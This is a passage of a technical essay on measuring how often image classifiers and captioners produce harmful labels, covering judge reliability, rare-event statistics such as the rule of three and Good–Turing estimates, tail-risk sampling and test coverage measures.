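Distribution-based tests compare the labels that different groups receive. If *P*(*ℓ* | *A*) is the share of images of group *A* that get the label *ℓ*, the tester computes *P*(*ℓ* | *A*) − *P*(*ℓ* | *B*) for every label and looks at the largest gaps. This can show that a tagger tends to label men by profession and women by appearance. It can also reveal a word that nobody had thought of as a problem.

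Wang and colleagues used a version of this to sort through VinVL's mistakes. They first flagged every caption with a word that the human labels or captions didn't support, which came to 65% of the captions for COCO and 79% for Conceptual Captions. Many of these were false alarms. WordNet treats "street" as a kind of "road", for example, so the program could flag "street" as too specific. To decide which mistakes to read first, they scored each word by

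*P*(group, word) − *P*(group) × *P*(word)

which measures how much more often the word and the group occur together than they would by chance. Suppose women appear in half of the images and "baby" applies to 4%. By chance, the two would coincide in 2% of the images. If they coincide in 3%, the score is 0.01, which is above the team's threshold of 0.005, so a caption that wrongly mentions a baby goes on the reading list. "Apple" would probably score near zero.

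The tester still has to know which group each person belongs to, usually from strangers' guesses based on the photo. Someone also has to decide which gaps do harm. Wang and colleagues found that, of 500 types of object, VinVL correctly mentioned 23 at different rates for men and women, including ties and dresses. If they tested all 500 at the usual 95% level, chance alone would produce about 25. Their result for ties is plausible, but the total is weak evidence of stereotyping. Rare errors are even harder to detect this way, because one "gorilla" label among 10,000 photos of Black people changes the share with that label by 0.01 percentage points.

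Performance-based tests can detect erasure because they compare how often the labels are correct for each group. Wang and colleagues checked how often VinVL failed to mention a person who filled a good part of the picture. The gap between people with darker and lighter skin was 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies the approach to 194 models, relating each model's design to its accuracy on the group it handles worst.

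But a performance-based test needs correct answers to compare with, and Ali and colleagues point out that some labels have none. People from different backgrounds would mostly agree on whether a photo shows someone wearing glasses, but not on whether it shows a trustworthy person. For labels like "trustworthy", Ali and colleagues propose that the classifier apply the label to every group at the same rate. That is a choice about fairness, and they show that different choices lead to measures that no system can satisfy all at once.

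A classifier can also perform equally badly for every group. The early version of Google's software that tagged people of all races as dogs might have passed a test of equal performance. Accuracy scores also give an insulting mistake the same weight as a trivial one.

Perturbation-based tests change one thing in a picture and check whether the labels change. Katzman and colleagues suggest adding a wheelchair or other assistive device to a photo of a person to see whether the system stops returning "person", or adding a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, to see whether it returns "costume". The red circle experiment was a test of this kind. Of the four methods, this one is probably the best for finding a cause because everything else in the picture stays the same, but someone has to think of the change first.

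Internals-based tests look inside the model. A saliency map, for instance, shows which parts of a picture contributed most to a label. If a system wrongly labels a woman "man" and the map highlights the truck beside her, the tester has found a stereotype without a list of offensive words. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the biases in models' internal representations with the results of searches that use those models. The paper reports that bias carries over from the representations to the search results, but acknowledges that it hasn't fully established causation. These tests require access to the model's internals, which a customer who sends photos to Amazon's or Microsoft's tagger doesn't have.

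Katzman and colleagues recommend using several approaches together, because each can reveal something about all four types of harm and none is definitive. That seems right, although with any of them somebody still has to decide whether a gap, a mistake or a changed label is harmful.

The same is true if the model supplies the words. *BiasDora* (2024) collects the words that models produce in open-ended replies and keeps those with a strong statistical link to a social group. Automatic tools then score the words for properties such as sentiment and toxicity. Testers no longer need a list, but the result depends on how good the tools are.

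### People and models as judges

People often disagree about what is offensive. Yang and colleagues describe research by Beers Fägersten, who asked people to rate swear words from 1 to 10, sometimes without context and sometimes within a short dialogue. The ratings depended heavily on the dialogue and on the rater's gender and race. Yang and colleagues also cite research that found that native and non-native English speakers rate words differently.

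The students who audited ImageNet were told to mark doubtful categories as sensitive. That was sensible for a clean-up, but they would have marked fewer than 1,593 categories if they had needed to be certain. Yang and colleagues call offensiveness "subjective and also constantly evolving" and planned to let the public report words that the students had not marked.

Human judges are also slow, so researchers often use a program or a language model to judge outputs instead. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model produce harmful output. Language models served as judges in 35 of the papers and humans in only 13. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

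Wan and colleagues then gave eight automatic judges the same replies from two of Meta's language models to requests for harmful material, such as bomb instructions or fake news. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand and found 48 harmful. The judges rated between 1.9% and 7.7% of a given model's replies harmful.

All eight judges agreed on 89% of the replies, passing 918 and flagging 10, but nearly all of those replies were harmless. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful replies.

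For this reason, Wan and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

*κ* = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

Here *p_o* is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags something. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the human on 95% of these replies and score a kappa of 0. OpenAI's moderation tool agreed on 92% and scored 0.21, because it missed 35 of the 48 harmful replies and flagged 45 harmless ones, some of which were refusals that mentioned bombs. The best judge, GPT-4o with a prompt that set out criteria for harm and asked for a yes or no, scored 0.81.

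The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. Human labelers found similar rates of harmful replies, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Under one automatic judge, the rates were 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while under OpenAI's tool they were 3.5% and 7.7%. The rate also depended on the scoring rule. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as harmful and 1.3% if only scores of 5 did.

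These figures apply to image labels only loosely, because the judges read text, one person supplied the "correct" answers, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models would probably make fewer plain mistakes, but someone would still have to tell them which view of harm to take, since some of the disagreement came from different ideas of harm. Two judges classed an absurd fake news story about pirates demanding someone's underwear as violence, and two others classed it as parody.

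Image labels are also hard to judge because the judge has to understand the picture. A person or model that doesn't recognise a concentration camp in a photo will see nothing wrong with the label "jungle gym". Wan and colleagues noticed a similar problem with text, where an annotator might accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. A model judge that uses the same image encoder as the classifier may well misread the same photos.

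Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they mean by harm, check the judge against a small sample that people have labelled, and consider reporting results from more than one judge. Checking is especially important when harm is rare. In their experiment, a judge called Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 20 of the 992 harmless ones, or 2%. If a judge with the same error rates checked a million labelled images, of which 100 had a harmful label, it would catch about 94 of them and raise about 20,000 false alarms. A person could review just the flagged cases in about 28 hours, at five seconds each. But a tester who reported the judge's count without this review would put the rate of harm at about 2%, which is about 200 times the true rate.

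## How many images it takes to find a rare harmful label

Suppose a tester has a judge that never makes mistakes and a random sample of the photos that people will upload. The classifier labels every photo in the sample, and the judge finds no harmful labels. The classifier may still produce harmful labels on other photos, but they can't be very common, or the sample would probably have included one.

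### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that an image gets a harmful label. The chance that one image is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent images are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

1. Set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

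Under the rule of three, if *n* random images produce no harmful labels, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications in more than 30 patients.

Suppose a photo service labels a billion images a day. The table shows the highest rate of harmful labels that is still plausible after a sample contains none, and how many images a day would get a harmful label at that rate.

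| Clean images in the sample | Highest rate left open | Harmful labels per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

OpenAI's 2021 test of CLIP used 10,000 images. Even if CLIP had given none of them a harmful label, a service of this size could still have produced 300,000 harmful labels a day.

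At the speeds assumed earlier, one chip could label 30 million images in about ten days, but a person would need about 21 working years to judge the results. A model could judge them much faster, but its false alarms would probably far outnumber the real cases.

A classifier also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of harmful labels were one in 20 million, half the limit in the last row, it would have only a 22% chance of labeling 30 million images without a harmful label. A tester who finds one harmful label can extend the sample instead of failing the classifier, but then needs about 47 million images in total to support the same limit.

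The rule of three uses only the sample, and some statisticians think this wastes knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule puts the new agent's risk below 1.8%, which is 12 times the old risk, so it doesn't much help a doctor choose between them. If the doctor starts by believing the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one, the same 167 patients lower the 95% limit to 0.11%.

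A developer with good records on an earlier classifier could reason in the same way and use far fewer images. But the answer then depends heavily on the starting belief. Winkler and colleagues show that even starting beliefs meant to be neutral give limits from almost zero to 1.8%. A new classifier may also fail in ways that the old one didn't. The two *DataComp* models differed sharply in their crime-related labels, even though they came from the same project.

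The same arithmetic applies to testing software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester would have to run it for 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

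They also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix bugs one by one, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. For one program, the line reached the required rate after 23 bug fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years.

Photo labels are an easier case. The tolerable failure rate is higher, and computers can label test images quickly without waiting for users to upload them. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates in a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. But they add that someone also has to decide whether each output is correct. For image labels, this step takes the most work.

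### The same calculation for one kind of image

A classifier can have a low overall rate of harmful labels but a high rate for a small group of images. Suppose one in a million uploads shows people in a particular religious dress at a wedding. A random sample of 30 million images would contain about 30 of these. If none of the 30 receives a harmful label, the rate for this group could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

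The service receives 1,000 such images a day, so at a rate of 10% it would put harmful labels on 100 of them. That is also the highest daily total of harmful labels that the sample of 30 million could not rule out. The service could therefore have passed the test even if all 100 harmful labels fell on the same small group of people.

To bring the limit for this kind down to 1%, the tester needs 300 clean images of it. A random sample would need about 300 million images to include that many, so collecting them on purpose makes more sense. Doing this for all 100 million kinds in the earlier example would take 30 billion images.

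Drug regulators already apply the rule to parts of a sample. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, companies use it to set an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that nobody in a trial had, and it also works for separate age and gender groups. The paper notes that a side effect nobody observed can end up with a higher official frequency than it really has. Image tests would have the same problem, because a kind with ten clean images would look more dangerous than a kind with 1,000, even if the only difference was the number of images tested.

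Testing many kinds also makes it more likely that at least one will produce only clean images by luck. If 100 kinds each had a true rate of exactly 1%, about five would do so in a test of 300 images each.

### Sampling more where harm is likely

Social media companies face a similar problem when they estimate how often people see posts that break the rules. Meta says that for rarely viewed violations it can estimate only an upper limit, because a precise figure would need a very large sample. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) argues that simple random sampling could disproportionately burden companies that must report such figures under EU law, and proposes stratified sampling instead.

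In stratified sampling, the tester divides the images into groups, samples each group and weights each result by the group's share of all images. Suppose a program marks 1% of images as risky. The tester checks the labels on 10,000 risky images and finds 20 harmful ones, then checks 10,000 of the other images and finds none. The risky group's rate is 0.2%, so it contributes 0.01 × 0.002, or 20 harmful labels per million images, to the overall estimate. A simple random sample of 20,000 images would probably have contained no harmful labels.

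This is a large gain, but only for the harms that the program was trained to detect. A sample of 10,000 images from the other 99% had no harmful labels, but by the rule of three, that group could still contribute about 300 harmful labels per million images, or 15 times as many as the risky group. A program trained on known insults would probably have put Flickr's concentration camp photos in the other 99%.

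Companies are also trying to make judging cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a model helps choose the sample and a language model judges it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has also begun using AI to help measure violations.

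### Estimating what the sample missed

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of harm but does not show how many kinds of image the sample left out. The unseen mass is the probability that the next image in use belongs to a kind absent from the sample. A simple method can estimate it, even though the tester has no data on those kinds. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime work on German Enigma ciphers.

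The Good–Turing estimate is

*U* ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a sample of *n* images. Take ten photos, of which four show beaches, three show birthday parties, one shows a dog, one a concert and one a hospital ward. Three kinds appear once, so the estimate is 3/10. The next photo has roughly a 30% chance of being something new.

This works because setting aside each photo in turn shows how often a photo is of a kind missing from the other nine. The dog, concert and hospital ward photos would each be new, but the beach and birthday photos would not. The method therefore estimates a three in ten chance that the next photo will be of a new kind. This estimate is slightly too high on average, because each check compares a photo with nine others while the next photo will be compared with all ten, but the average excess is at most 1/*n*.

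Software testers use the method to decide when to stop testing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which one program generates inputs and feeds them to another to try to make it crash. Each route that an input can take through the code counts as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer in Böhme's example had found 447 routes that only one input had taken, so the chance that the next input would find a new route was about 7 in a million. After a day, the chance was below 1 in a million.

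Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, instead count distinct defects to help a tester decide whether to release a product. They treat each report from a trial user as one draw. The share of reports that describe a defect no other trial user encountered estimates the share of future users who will encounter a new one.

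The estimate they call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation, 20 defects were equally common. With samples of 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. With 50 reports, that share was 57%. Someone who wants the 95% confidence of the rule of three has to add a margin for error.

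That margin can be large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error for a sample of *n* images is about 0.6/*n* in the worst case. For 10,000 images, the typical error is therefore up to 0.8 percentage points. A tester can use the estimate to tell whether the sample missed 5% of use or 20%, but can't use it to confirm that the sample missed only one image in ten million.

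How well the method estimates harm depends on what the tester counts. In the fuzzing example, an input that takes a known route probably won't reveal a new crash, so the chance of a new crash is probably no higher than the chance of a new route. Kinds of image predict the result less reliably than routes through code. A classifier can label one birthday photo correctly and apply an insulting label to someone in the next, and most new kinds will cause no harm. The unseen mass could therefore be higher or lower than the rate of harmful labels the test missed.

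A tester could count distinct harmful pairs instead. If a million images produce five different harmful pairs, three of which appear only once, the chance that the next image produces a new harmful pair is about 3 in a million. But if the sample contains no harmful pairs, this estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, so the rule of three is safer.

The estimate also requires a sample that keeps its repeats. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using a list with one entry per defect, because every defect then appears once and the formula gives 100%. Removing similar pictures from an image collection to make it more varied likewise makes it unsuitable for this estimate.

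### Blind-spot mass

A single example of a kind is not much of a test, so a tester may want to know how much of everyday use falls on kinds with only a few examples. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, proposed a measure of this in April. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of kind *x* in use, and *N*(*x*) is the number of examples of it in a sample of *n*, then the blind-spot mass is

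*B_n*(τ) = the sum of *P*(*x*) over all kinds with *N*(*x*) < τ.

The threshold τ is the number of examples that the tester considers enough. With τ = 1, the blind-spot mass is the unseen mass.

Pal and colleagues tested movement data from wrist sensors and records of 275 hospital admissions, not images. In the sensor data, a kind is an activity, such as walking, combined with how the sensor was tilted and how vigorous the movement was. The hospital records were sorted by diagnosis code. At a threshold of five examples, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% for both. They conclude that people in other fields should expect similar figures. A photo service seems an obvious example.

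They computed these figures with plug-in probabilities, taking each kind's share of the sample as its true probability. A kind that never appeared in the sample therefore gets a probability of zero. With a threshold of one, the method would always give zero, however much the sample had missed.

The shortcut matters less at a threshold of five. Setting aside one example at a time, as before, shows that the shortcut estimates the blind-spot mass for a threshold of four. The true figure for a threshold of five is probably a little higher than 94.9%, and it can't be much higher.

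A bigger problem is that the answer depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. They show this with a public set of 1,533 short recordings. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gives 14 kinds, adding tilt gives 44, and adding vigour gives 78, and the blind-spot mass rises each time. But even 78 kinds could not produce a figure near 95%, because 77 kinds with four recordings each would hold only 20% of the data.

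The 94.9% for movement data came from dividing a different set, 1,674 recordings of 12 activities, into much finer kinds. There must have been about 400 kinds for that share of the recordings to fall in kinds with four or fewer. In the hospital data, the figure means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis shared by at most three others, which is unsurprising with so many possible diagnoses and so few patients.

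The match between the two figures is weak evidence of a general law, because a different level of detail would have given a different number. A tester of image classifiers could report almost any blind-spot mass by choosing how finely to sort photos, from two kinds ("indoors" and "outdoors") to 100 million. The number can be interpreted only alongside the list of kinds, and two tests can be compared only if they use the same list.

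A blind spot also differs from a failure. A classifier may label a rare kind of image correctly because that kind resembles common ones, and it may mislabel a common kind, such as a photo of two friends.

The measure is more useful for deciding what to collect next. Pal and colleagues break down the total to see which kinds contribute most, and they suggest weighting each kind by how much an error would matter. In their example, a fall has a weight of 1 and walking 0.2. Someone testing photo labels could give pictures of people more weight than pictures of rocks.

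### Forecasting from a small sample

The rule of three treats every clean output alike, but some are closer to failure than others. Language model researchers have tried to use these near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the answer the model gave was harmless. This probability is tiny for most questions but much larger for a few. The highest value in a sample tends to rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to estimate the highest value in a larger sample.

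Forecasts based on 900 questions estimated the risk of the riskiest question among 90,000, and for misuse, 86% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and they made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

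In a separate test, researchers forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. Their forecasts from 1,000 questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average. An error that large could change a company's decision about whether to release a product. But without a forecast, a developer who found no harmful answers among 1,000 would know only that the rate of harmful answers was probably below 0.3%.

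These results are all for language models. Something similar might work for a tagger, because a tagger gives every tag a score. If "gorilla" scores 50 on a photo of a person and the threshold is 55, the tester can see a near miss that a list of the returned labels would not show. It is unknown whether these scores rise as regularly as the probabilities in language models. The tester would also have to know which tags to watch, so the method could help with "gorilla" but probably not with "jungle gym".

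The researchers never forecast beyond about a thousand times their sample size, because they needed real results to check against. They think the method could extend to billions of questions. Butler and Finelli would object that a model that fits measurable failure rates may not fit much lower ones, and that no affordable experiment can check whether it does. The forecasts seem most useful as warnings. A forecast of harmful labels gives the developer a good reason to delay, but a reassuring forecast for a billion images deserves much less trust.

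### Asking about the same image more than once

A tagger gives the same image the same labels every time if its settings don't change. But many captioners choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same photo can get a harmless caption on one run and an insulting one on the next. The rule of three also applies to repeated captions of one photo. For a single clean caption, the exact calculation is 1 − *p* = 0.05, where *p* is the harm rate, so the tester has ruled out only rates above 95%. The tester needs 300 clean captions of the same photo to lower that limit to 1%.

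Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much difference this makes for text in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They gave five language models 313 harmful requests. Each model first replied once to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, and then gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful reply.

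| Model | One reply | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the model that judged the replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even when every reply was harmless. But for Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged at least one reply to only 17.9% of requests. Unless it made far more mistakes on the other models' replies, most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B is real.

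Ten thousand replies to every request is too many for a routine test, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. The tester takes replies from a modified version of the model that produces harmful text more often, then corrects for the modification. If the modified version is 100 times as likely to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one-hundredth of a case. This gave results similar to the slow method's with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate a harm rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

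The tester needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who only sends in photos could not use this method. It also gives the harm rate for only one input at a time, and small changes in wording can change that rate a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rephrasing raised Qwen2.5-7B's chance of giving a harmful reply from 0.02% to 45%. Captioners also receive written instructions, so results from a test with one instruction may be a poor guide to how they behave with another.

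Finally, the researchers used the rates for some of these rephrased requests to accurately predict the worst rates among the rest. But they split the 7,725 rephrasings at random, so almost all the "unseen" requests were new wordings of requests they had already measured. The result shows that forecasts work when future inputs closely resemble the test inputs, which is the easiest case.

### When test images differ from images in use

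All these methods assume that test images come from the same pool as the images people will upload and are drawn independently. The biometric testing standard *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (BSI, 2006) includes this condition in the heading above its entry on the rule of three. Photo collections often violate both parts of the condition.

Suppose a share *d* of the images in use comes from sources that the tester cannot sample. Even if every image in the sample is clean, all the images from those sources could get harmful labels, so the highest rate left open is

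*d* + (1 − *d*) × 3/*n*.

A larger sample shrinks the second term but not the first. If the tester has no access to one image in 100,000, then 30 million clean images limit the rate to about one in 100,000, which is 100 times the figure from the rule of three. The inaccessible images are unlikely to all get harmful labels, but the sample gives no evidence about them.

Such gaps are common. Private albums are hard to sample, and Conceptual Captions excludes pictures with profane text. The images people will upload to a new product don't exist yet. A trial with early users helps, although Google's 2015 failure suggests that a company's own employees may not take the same pictures as its customers. With a zero-shot classifier, the tester also has to sample the lists of labels people will supply.

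Test photos are not independent when people take many similar pictures. Suppose 300 test photos come from ten parties, with 30 nearly identical shots of each. The rule of three gives a limit of 1%. But if the shots from each party all succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent samples, and the limit is about 26%. The movement data in *Blind-Spot Mass* has the same weakness, because the 1,533 public recordings came from two people and neighbouring recordings overlap by half.

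The way people use a model also changes after the test. Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and later questions come from the same source, but acknowledge that people may adapt their questions to the model or use it in new settings. With an image classifier, someone might see a report of an insulting label and try similar pictures to see if it happens again. An error that occurred once in ten million images in ordinary use could then become fairly common.

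Developers also change the system. If a tester finds a harmful label after 20 million images and the developer fixes the problem, the earlier results describe the old version. Running the same images through the new version takes little work and can catch new mistakes. But because the developer has adjusted the system to pass on those images, they are no longer a random sample for it, and using the rule of three requires a new sample.

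## Measuring how much of the space a test has covered

A random sample of uploads will contain plenty of beaches and birthday parties and very little that is unusual. A tester can instead list the situations that a test ought to include and keep track of how many it has reached. The share reached is the test's coverage:

coverage = items the test has exercised / items on the list

Coverage is the share of items on a list that a test has reached. The items can be labels, parts of the model or kinds of image. The meaning of a figure such as 90% depends on what is on the list and on whether reaching an item would expose a fault there.

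### What a coverage measure needs

*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that any coverage measure needs three properties. Adding a test should never lower it, the order of the tests should not affect it, and it should have a known maximum so that the tester can tell when to stop. A count of how many items on a fixed list have been tested has all three properties.

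A measure can have these properties and still be useless. Suppose a tester counts how many of a tagger's 10,000 tags have appeared at least once. One correctly labelled zoo photo covers "gorilla", so the test can reach 100% coverage without including any photo like Alciné's.

The tester therefore also needs a reason to think that higher coverage finds more failures. Guo, Tao and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on testing neural networks this way in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). They call the link between coverage and finding errors an "underlying assumption" of the method, and they list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

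### Neuron coverage

Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. This is useful because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. But code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input ran all the code of most of the systems they tested.

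They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit in the network that combines numbers from earlier units and passes on one number of its own. Neuron coverage is

*NC* = neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one test input / all neurons

where *t* is a threshold that the tester chooses. The single input that ran all the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. At a threshold of 0, four count as active and coverage is 67%. At 0.75, only one does, and coverage is 17%. Across the eight real networks in the study, the original test images covered an average of 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

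Pei and colleagues use a picture of a clown to explain the appeal of neuron coverage. Suppose a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red things. Few pictures show a red nose like the clown's, so an ordinary test will probably miss an error that occurs only when both neurons are active. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so a photo of an ordinary face and a photo of a red car would cover both neurons without ever activating them together.

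The program DeepXplore altered pictures and other inputs for 15 networks and found thousands of mistakes, on average one per second for each network on an ordinary laptop. It also reached 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. But besides trying to activate new neurons, it looked for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, since at least one of them is then probably wrong. Searching for disagreements will find mistakes whether or not coverage helps. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes such early successes in general more to the search for errors than to high coverage.

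Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether networks misclassify images more often in test sets with higher coverage. They took two standard methods for altering a picture slightly so that a network misclassifies it, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. By varying the strength of this term, they produced 2,095 sets of test images with different levels of coverage.

Tests with higher neuron coverage mostly did not find more defects. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of pictures that fooled the network, 33 were negative and only two were strong and positive. Both of those came from the same small network for reading handwritten digits and the same method of altering pictures. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures look less natural. The researchers conclude that raising neuron coverage makes it harder to build a good test, but most of the correlations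 were weak, so it may be safer to conclude that coverage is weak evidence of a test's quality either way. A "defect" in this experiment was also a deliberately altered picture that the network misread, which is very different from an insulting label on an ordinary photo.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided searches with searches that follow the network's gradients towards a mistake. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found the coverage-guided searches less effective at finding defects.

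Newer measures are meant to describe the network's activity in more detail, but they can create new problems. Neural Coverage, from 2023, replaces the threshold with the spread of neurons' outputs and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues give an example with a single neuron. If two images produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the test has grown.

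The measure's designers proposed updating the figure only when it rises. The result then depends on the order of the images. The tester gets 62.5 by starting with the fives and 100 by starting with the tens. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10%. The measure also has no maximum, so nobody can say what a complete test would score.

Some coverage measures have done badly, but Kim and colleagues mention one, called Input Domain Coverage, that correlates strongly with finding faults. A separate model learns features that describe the inputs, and the tester counts which combinations of those features the test includes. The measure does not depend on the network being tested.

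### Covering combinations of features

Counting combinations is an older idea from software testing. Even a few features, such as setting, lighting and clothing, can combine into many kinds of image, as described earlier. A test has full t-way coverage if, for any *t* features, every combination of their values appears in at least one test image. This takes less work than covering every combination of all the features. For a test that falls short, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear.

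A set of tests with full t-way coverage is called a covering array. Petke (2017), in *Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, shows a small one with three features of two values each. An array like this is easy to build by hand for photos. The setting can be indoors or outdoors, the lighting bright or dim, and the clothing everyday or ceremonial, which makes eight kinds of photo. Two-way coverage, also called pairwise coverage, requires all four combinations of setting and lighting, of setting and clothing, and of lighting and clothing.

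1. Setting and lighting have four combinations, so the tester needs at least four photos, one for each.
2. Put everyday clothing in the bright indoor photo.
3. The tester also needs ceremonial clothing indoors, so it goes in the dim indoor photo.
4. The tester needs ceremonial clothing in bright light as well, so it goes in the bright outdoor photo.
5. The dim outdoor photo gets everyday clothing, which supplies the last missing pairs.

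| Photo | Setting | Lighting | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indoors | Bright | Everyday |
| 2 | Indoors | Dim | Ceremonial |
| 3 | Outdoors | Bright | Ceremonial |
| 4 | Outdoors | Dim | Everyday |

Four photos cover all 12 pairs of conditions but only four of the eight kinds of photo. A classifier that gives people insulting labels only when they wear ceremonial clothing outdoors in dim light can therefore pass a test with 100% pairwise coverage.

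The reduction is much larger with more features. In the earlier example with eight features and 100 million kinds of image, one photo covers 56 of the 56,000 combinations of three values at once. A three-way covering array therefore needs at least 1,000 photos. In practice it will need more, but far fewer than 100 million.

The method assumes that most failures involve only a few features, as Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) state in *TestifAI*. There is evidence for this in ordinary software but less for image classifiers, although *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* reports a link between coverage and test error on handwritten digits.

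Measuring coverage also requires dividing continuous features such as brightness into a few values, so a photo taken by candlelight may count as covering every dim scene. Even then, one photo per combination is weak evidence. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) therefore makes 100 pictures for each pairing of eight objects with eight backgrounds, or 6,400 pictures for just two features.

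Testers use a covering array because it gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. But the array is not a random sample, so they can't apply the rule of three to the results or use them to estimate the unseen mass.

### Generating the pictures

A covering array is a shopping list, and some of the items may be hard to find. *Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision Datasets* (2020) uses such arrays to design image collections, but someone still has to obtain an image for every row. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, had an image generator make them. Their method, PromptAttack, works like this:

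1. An expert chooses the features and their possible values.
2. A program selects kinds of image that together give three-way coverage.
3. A template turns each kind into a description, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest".
4. The image generator Stable Diffusion makes 16 pictures from each description.
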